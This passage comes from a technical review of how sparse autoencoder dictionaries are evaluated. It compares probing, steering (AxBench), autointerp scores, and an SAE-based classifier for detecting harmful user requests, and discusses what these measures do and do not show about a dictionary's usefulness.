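| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, on eight tasks | Against logistic regression | Often worse |

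The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. The results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar, although Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat the covariate shift test on that model.

Adding many SAE probes to the set may have put SAEs at a disadvantage, since each extra probe is another chance to pick one that does well only on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but the best SAE probe also did worse than the baselines when they compared the two directly. They also used test results from the standard condition to decide which SAEs to include, which slightly favoured SAEs.

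A single latent can fail under covariate shift in a way its explanation doesn't indicate. One latent, explained as "mentions of living rooms or parlors", detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99 or higher. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model remove latents whose explanations seemed irrelevant. This raised the AUC on two shifted tasks by 0.024 and 0.052 but didn't help on a third, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

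An earlier report from Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same method on a sample of 46 tasks. When the SAE probes and the baselines both used only the last token, the SAE probes won on one task (2.2%). Using the highest activation raised this to nine (19.6%), but it fell to four (8.7%) when the baselines could also draw on the whole text, through a classifier that learns which tokens to attend to. The counts are small, but most of the apparent advantage came from giving the SAE probes more of the text than the baselines.

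### What the negative result means for comparing dictionaries

SAE latents are computed from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. With enough data, a good classifier on the full activation should always do at least as well as one on the latents. An SAE's loss in this comparison is therefore weak evidence that its latents are unclear, and it gives no reason to prefer neurons or transcoders, which would face the same limit. AUC also doesn't measure ease of inspection, which may justify some loss of accuracy, since a person can look through 16 latents more easily than the 3,584 coordinates of a full activation.

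The same study also found that width made almost no difference to probing, with a very slight advantage for smaller SAEs, while a higher L0 helped. This agrees with SAEBench, but Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally had better probe scores. They included much smaller dictionaries, down to 2,048 latents, so width may help only up to a certain size.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, using SAEs from SAEBench. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. With only eight designs, a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Most of the newer designs were promoted for better reconstruction, but they did not clearly improve concept detection.

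Artificial data help to locate the problem because the right answer is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench, and the classifiers' average F1 was 0.974. The best SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest feature. Every feature in these data is a direction by design, so the SAEs' errors can't be due to concepts that directions fail to capture.

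The comparison is slightly uneven because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a threshold for each supervised classifier but counted a latent as active whenever it was above zero. Faint activations caused by overlapping features therefore count as false positives. Precision fell and recall rose as L0 increased. A poorly placed threshold would produce this pattern, but mixed latents could too. Tuning a threshold for each latent would show how much of the gap between latents and classifiers remains. In Chanin's artificial probing tasks, classifiers using 16 latents usually exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, so much of the information missing from one latent at a threshold of zero seems to be present in the dictionary.

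### Finding concepts nobody has listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong task. Probing tests whether a method can detect a concept that a person has already named, whereas in discovery the person has a question, such as what makes readers click on a headline, and the method has to supply the concept. A supervised classifier can't be trained for a concept that nobody has thought of, but an SAE offers a list of candidate concepts to search.

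Their main example is a 2025 study by Movva and colleagues, who trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, word counts, direct prompting of a language model, or the same procedure without the SAE. Human raters also found them more helpful. The baseline without the SAE makes the study a comparison of decompositions, because it replaces the SAE's latents with the original coordinates and keeps the other steps the same.

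Other examples from 2025 concern language models themselves:

- Anthropic researchers found that a model writing a rhyming couplet had a "rabbit" feature active before it began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Interventions on the model supported this.
- Researchers comparing two versions of the OLMo 2 model used SAE latents to find that the larger one was better at reproducing archaic spellings in historical texts.
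- An analysis of human preference data found that raters often favoured toxic responses and tended to reject those that stressed environmental sustainability.

Peng and colleagues explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in probing. Once a latent has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the data for that concept directly and no longer needs the latent. Even if the latent misses some of the headlines it should detect, the researcher can use the labels to test whether the concept predicts engagement. Probing has no such second step, so every miss counts against the result.

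The distinction fits the published results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, and Movva is an author of both the position paper and its leading example. Some evidence also counts against it. Kantamneni and colleagues used one SAE latent to discover that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and another to discover that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing more often ended in a full stop. These are the kind of discoveries Peng and colleagues have in mind. But the SAE wasn't necessary for either, because Kantamneni and colleagues later reached the same conclusions with ordinary logistic regression, by looking at the examples or tokens on which the classifier responded most strongly.

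In the version published at a 2026 conference, Peng and colleagues also cite newer work in which SAEs compete with baselines on known concepts, and they don't rule out further progress there. Their argument is mostly about whether SAEs are useful at all, rather than which SAE is best. But it does show that sparse probing gives a dictionary no credit for a clear latent whose concept isn't on the evaluator's list. The headline study suggests a way to test for such concepts. Each method would propose concepts that predict some outcome, and the evaluator would count how many still predict it in new data labelled for those concepts.

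## Whether higher scores mean a more useful decomposition

Suppose one dictionary still scores higher than another after every check on cues, noise, sampling, size and chance. Someone choosing between them also needs to know whether the score predicts how well the latents will work for their intended use.

A decomposition can be useful in at least three ways. It can help researchers change a model's behaviour as intended, for example by amplifying a latent for baseball so that the model writes about baseball. It can do a practical job, such as flagging harmful requests, better than simpler tools. It can also help researchers find out something true about a model or a dataset. A latent that serves one of these purposes can fail at the others.

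### How AxBench measures steering

Changing what a model writes by editing its activations is called steering. With an SAE, the usual method adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction d to the activation x:

$$x' = x + s\,m\,d$$

Here m is the latent's highest activation on ordinary text and s sets the strength.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this method with prompting, fine-tuning and several simple ways of finding a direction. They took their concepts from Neuronpedia's explanations of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The steered model answers ten everyday instructions, and a language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

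$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, as happens when a model only repeats "baseball". Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the strength and scored responses to the other five.

They also tested how well each method detects the concept in new texts. The table gives averages over the four layers.

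| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent whose explanation names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

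Difference in means, which simply subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, steered better than the SAE. The linear probe, another simple method, steered worse than the SAE latents even though its direction was among the best at detection. The gap between detecting a concept and producing it is therefore not unique to SAEs.

Comparing the two SAE rows separates a problem with explanations from a problem with steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detects a concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. So for many concepts, the dictionary contained a much better detector than the latent whose explanation named the concept. The detection gain should be treated with some caution, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on the same texts, which a language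 model had written.

Wu and colleagues partly blame Neuronpedia's automated explanations, which tend to describe single tokens rather than more abstract concepts. The supervised methods also had 144 labelled examples per concept, whereas the ordinary SAE method had none.

### Autointerp and steering scores for 90 SAEs

AxBench tested only one family of SAEs, so its results cannot show whether SAEs with higher autointerp scores steer better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 90 SAEs with 16,000 latents each, one for every combination of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated) and six levels of sparsity (L0 from about 50 to 820). For each SAE, they computed SAEBench's autointerp score on 1,000 latents and AxBench's steering score on 100 of those.

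They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The SAE with the higher autointerp score was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

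Part of this agreement seems to come from sparsity. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with a similar L0, the average τ fell to 0.165, and its interval included zero. The average also hides a trend:

| L0 | Kendall's τ | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs from three language models, so some of the agreement may reflect differences between models rather than between SAE designs. Only the result at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from chance. Still, the link is strongest at the sparsity levels researchers normally use, and the very dense SAEs lower the average.

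Wang and colleagues tested each SAE on concepts from its own latents. An SAE whose latents represent simple, easily produced topics may therefore steer better than one with subtler latents, even if both are equally accurate.

### Why an accurate explanation may not predict a latent's effect

Autointerp scores are weakly linked to steering because they depend only on the encoder. Chanin could therefore shuffle an SAE's decoder directions without lowering its score. Steering instead adds the decoder direction to the model's activations, and the later layers determine its effect on the output. Training connects the encoder and the decoder only through reconstruction.

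*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a more general version of this point. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, and the activations collected from all available texts are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. The functions $F(x) = x_1$ and $G(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$ both fit these data perfectly, but adding (0, 1) to the activation changes F by 0 and G by 5. Any statistic computed from the collected activations and outputs is the same whether the model computes F or G, so it can't be used to predict the effect of this edit.

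Researchers do have the network itself, however, and can compute how sensitive its output is to each direction. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an edit Δ as its estimated effect averaged over texts,

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

where H is the activation, F is an output such as the log probability of the right answer, and ∇F is the gradient of F. One backward pass per text is enough to compute it.

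Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with predictions from linear probes on SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When they set single latents to zero, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in only 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than chance, probably because it read only the last token and so predicted no change for a latent that fired only earlier in the text. In one example, which they picked after seeing the results, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

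Earlier experiments on neurons found a similar gap. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Used to predict when the neurons fire, these explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. They then tested whether neurons that supposedly represent a concept affect the model's output accordingly. They gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set selected neurons to the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should output 2001.

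Neurons selected by their explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks, except for numbers. But neurons that Huang and colleagues selected by how closely their activity followed the relevant tokens did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So activations can be informative about causes when they are measured on the task at hand, and some of the failure is due to the explanations. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task.

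Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe the difference as one between input features and output features. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into next-token predictions, which gives the 20 tokens the latent promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how far the highest-ranked token on the list rises:

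$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary.

One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it slightly did nothing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent in a later layer has an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High input scores were common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, and few latents had both. A clear explanation of when a latent fires is therefore least useful for predicting its steering effect in early layers, where latents mostly respond to recent input.

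### Descriptions of what a latent does

An explanation can cover a latent's effects if the explainer is given information about them. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave the explainer either the tokens that a latent's direction promotes or the tokens whose scores change most when the latent is amplified. They compared the resulting descriptions with ordinary ones based on activating texts.

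Each description was tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five that do not. The description passes if the first five activate the latent more on average. In the output test, a judge sees three sets of texts, one written while the latent was amplified and two written while random latents were amplified, and must choose the set that matches the description. A judge who guessed would be right a third of the time.

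Ordinary descriptions usually did better on the input test and output-based ones on the output test, with differences of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. For example, one latent fires on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but neither does alone. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests, 41% were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In the rest, one description added to the other or was more general.

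Later work also tries to measure effects directly. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the model's weights to predict which tokens a latent recognises and which it promotes, then tests these predictions by intervention. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) finds that amplifying the same latent can have different effects in different contexts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. A one-sentence description of a latent's effect may therefore be as incomplete as a one-sentence description of when it fires.

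### Choosing latents that steer well

If only some latents affect the output in a clear way, a poor average score may reflect the choice of latents more than the quality of the dictionary. Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. The layer 20 score is close to LoRA's (0.602), but only about half of prompting's.

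The filter accounts for only part of this improvement. Arad and colleagues already obtained 0.293 and 0.387 without it, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge's ratings vary. Filtering multiplied those scores by about 1.9 and 1.2, but it also removed concepts, so the filtered scores cover fewer concepts than the scores for LoRA and prompting. The higher average doesn't help someone who needs one of the removed concepts.

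Wang and colleagues proposed a different filter, based on how far amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its k most likely next tokens:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{amplified}} - C_k^{\text{normal}}, \qquad C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k}\log p_j$$

They kept latents with large changes in either direction. The average steering score on Gemma 2 2B was 0.133 with no filter, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with the new filter. They report an average gain of 52.5% over the output score, but their published averages for the three models imply about 30%. They also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which may have inflated the result.

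After this selection, Wang and colleagues conclude, the link between interpretability and utility disappears. But they did not correlate autointerp with the steering score after selection. They correlated it with the percentage gain from selection, and found a τ of −0.069. A simple example shows the difference:

| SAE | Autointerp | Steering before | Steering after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |
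| B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 150% |

The SAE with the higher autointerp score steers better before and after selection but has the smaller gain. Before selection, SAEs with higher autointerp scores tended to steer better, which makes a large percentage gain harder for them. The result shows that autointerp does not predict how much an SAE benefits from selecting latents. It does not show whether autointerp predicts which SAE steers best afterwards. The autointerp scores also covered all the sampled latents, not only the selected ones.

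More recent work has narrowed the gap with fine-tuning. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced automated explanations with human-written labels. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for latents whose activity matched the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, steering was about as good as AxBench's published LoRA result. Prompting was still better, and its scores rose too, probably because the tags are simpler than Neuronpedia's explanations.

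They had also filtered latents by output score, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. Latents chosen only for when they fire still steered well. This counts against the view of Arad and colleagues that activations are a poor guide to steering, at least for latents that closely match a common topic and have an accurate label. The result concerns a few hundred of the best matches in dictionaries of 131,000 latents, so it is weak evidence about the average latent.

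Feature splitting may also make it hard to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best choice. Latents that point in a similar direction to a linear probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which suggests including latents for the other parts of a split concept.

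### Where SAEBench's measures disagree about designs

Steering is only one use, and SAEBench's rankings show how much the choice of measure matters. Karvonen and colleagues ranked BatchTopK first on loss recovered at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. A researcher choosing by reconstruction alone would have passed over Matryoshka SAEs, although most of these differences shrank at a higher L0.

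Matryoshka SAEs led on five measures at a typical L0: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. Measures also disagree about other SAEs. P-annealing did better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on loss recovered.

The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than five measures would suggest, because Chanin later found two of them, SCR and TPP, too unreliable for evaluating SAEs, and sparse probing scores differed little between designs. Of the other two, absorption and RAVEL, only RAVEL tests whether an edit changes the model's answers as intended. The advantage may also depend on the model. Matryoshka SAEs had no lead on SCR on the much smaller Pythia 160M, and Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the smaller model handles concepts such as professions less well.

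Autointerp scores cannot settle the disagreement because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, designs are often hard to tell apart by these scores. Wang and colleagues' study of 90 SAEs does not help either, because it did not include Matryoshka SAEs.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, which could matter to people with no interest in interpretability. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, reasoning that a classifier built on a few meaningful latents should be less likely than an ordinary linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

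The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts set a harmless task involving harmful text, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

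Part of the cause is that the SAE leaves out some information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation had an AUC only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Autointerp scores do not measure this loss.

In some versions of the experiment, Smith and colleagues reset a share of the latents before the extra training so that they could learn concepts specific to chat. The resulting SAEs were better at detecting harmful intent than the original SAEs but had lower autointerp scores, even when latents that fired more often counted for more. The reset latents had received less training, and the many latents unrelated to harm still counted towards the autointerp average.

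Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to bring a major advance and gave research on them lower priority. They were less sure what had gone wrong. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, so limiting a classifier to a few latents would not favor the true signal.

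### Finding out something true

The same project had one clear success, which was finding a flaw in the datasets. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main test. This probably also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the same patterns.

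The latent only had to be readable for this purpose, because the researchers could then check the datasets themselves. The same was true of the headline study by Movva and colleagues. Autointerp should therefore be most relevant to discovery.

Even here, a high mean score is not enough to make a dictionary useful. The question-mark latent helped because the dictionary contained it and it ranked near the top for this comparison. A dictionary with a slightly lower mean score but a latent for the crucial pattern would have been more helpful than one with excellent explanations and no such latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes can reveal similar flaws.

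### Whether low usefulness counts against the scores

Autointerp was built to check explanations, not to predict steering, so a score that measures readability well has not failed just because readable latents turn out to be hard to steer with. The problem arises when a paper concludes from higher autointerp scores that its method is better in general.

The steering results may also understate the link between readability and use. Wang and colleagues based each steering score on 100 latents and a handful of instructions, and noise in either score makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If the scores follow normal distributions, a τ of 0.298 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.45. Suppose that 80% of the variance in autointerp scores and 50% of the variance in steering scores reflects real differences between SAEs. The correlation between the true values would then be

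$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.50}} \approx 0.71$$

These two percentages are only illustrative. Scoring each SAE again with new latents and instructions would supply the real ones.

Poor results on a task can also come from the task or from how researchers use the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from published SAEs by changing the labels, the concepts and the choice of latents. They also found answers that clearly included the intended topic but got a zero for it from AxBench's judge. Smith and colleagues say of their own negative result that failure on one task may only mean that the task did not suit SAEs.

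SAEs that lose to a supervised method can still differ in quality. If two SAEs have steering scores of 0.30 and 0.15, both fall far below prompting at 0.89, but one still scores twice as high as the other. AxBench and the harmful-intent study mainly help readers decide whether to use an SAE at all. Testing whether the better dictionary gets the higher autointerp score requires comparing several dictionaries on the same task, with the same concepts and the same rule for choosing latents. Wang and colleagues came closest to this, but their SAEs did not share a set of concepts. Repeating their study with one list of human-labelled concepts, and with Matryoshka SAEs and transcoders included, would show whether the modest agreement they found holds for the methods researchers now most want to compare.
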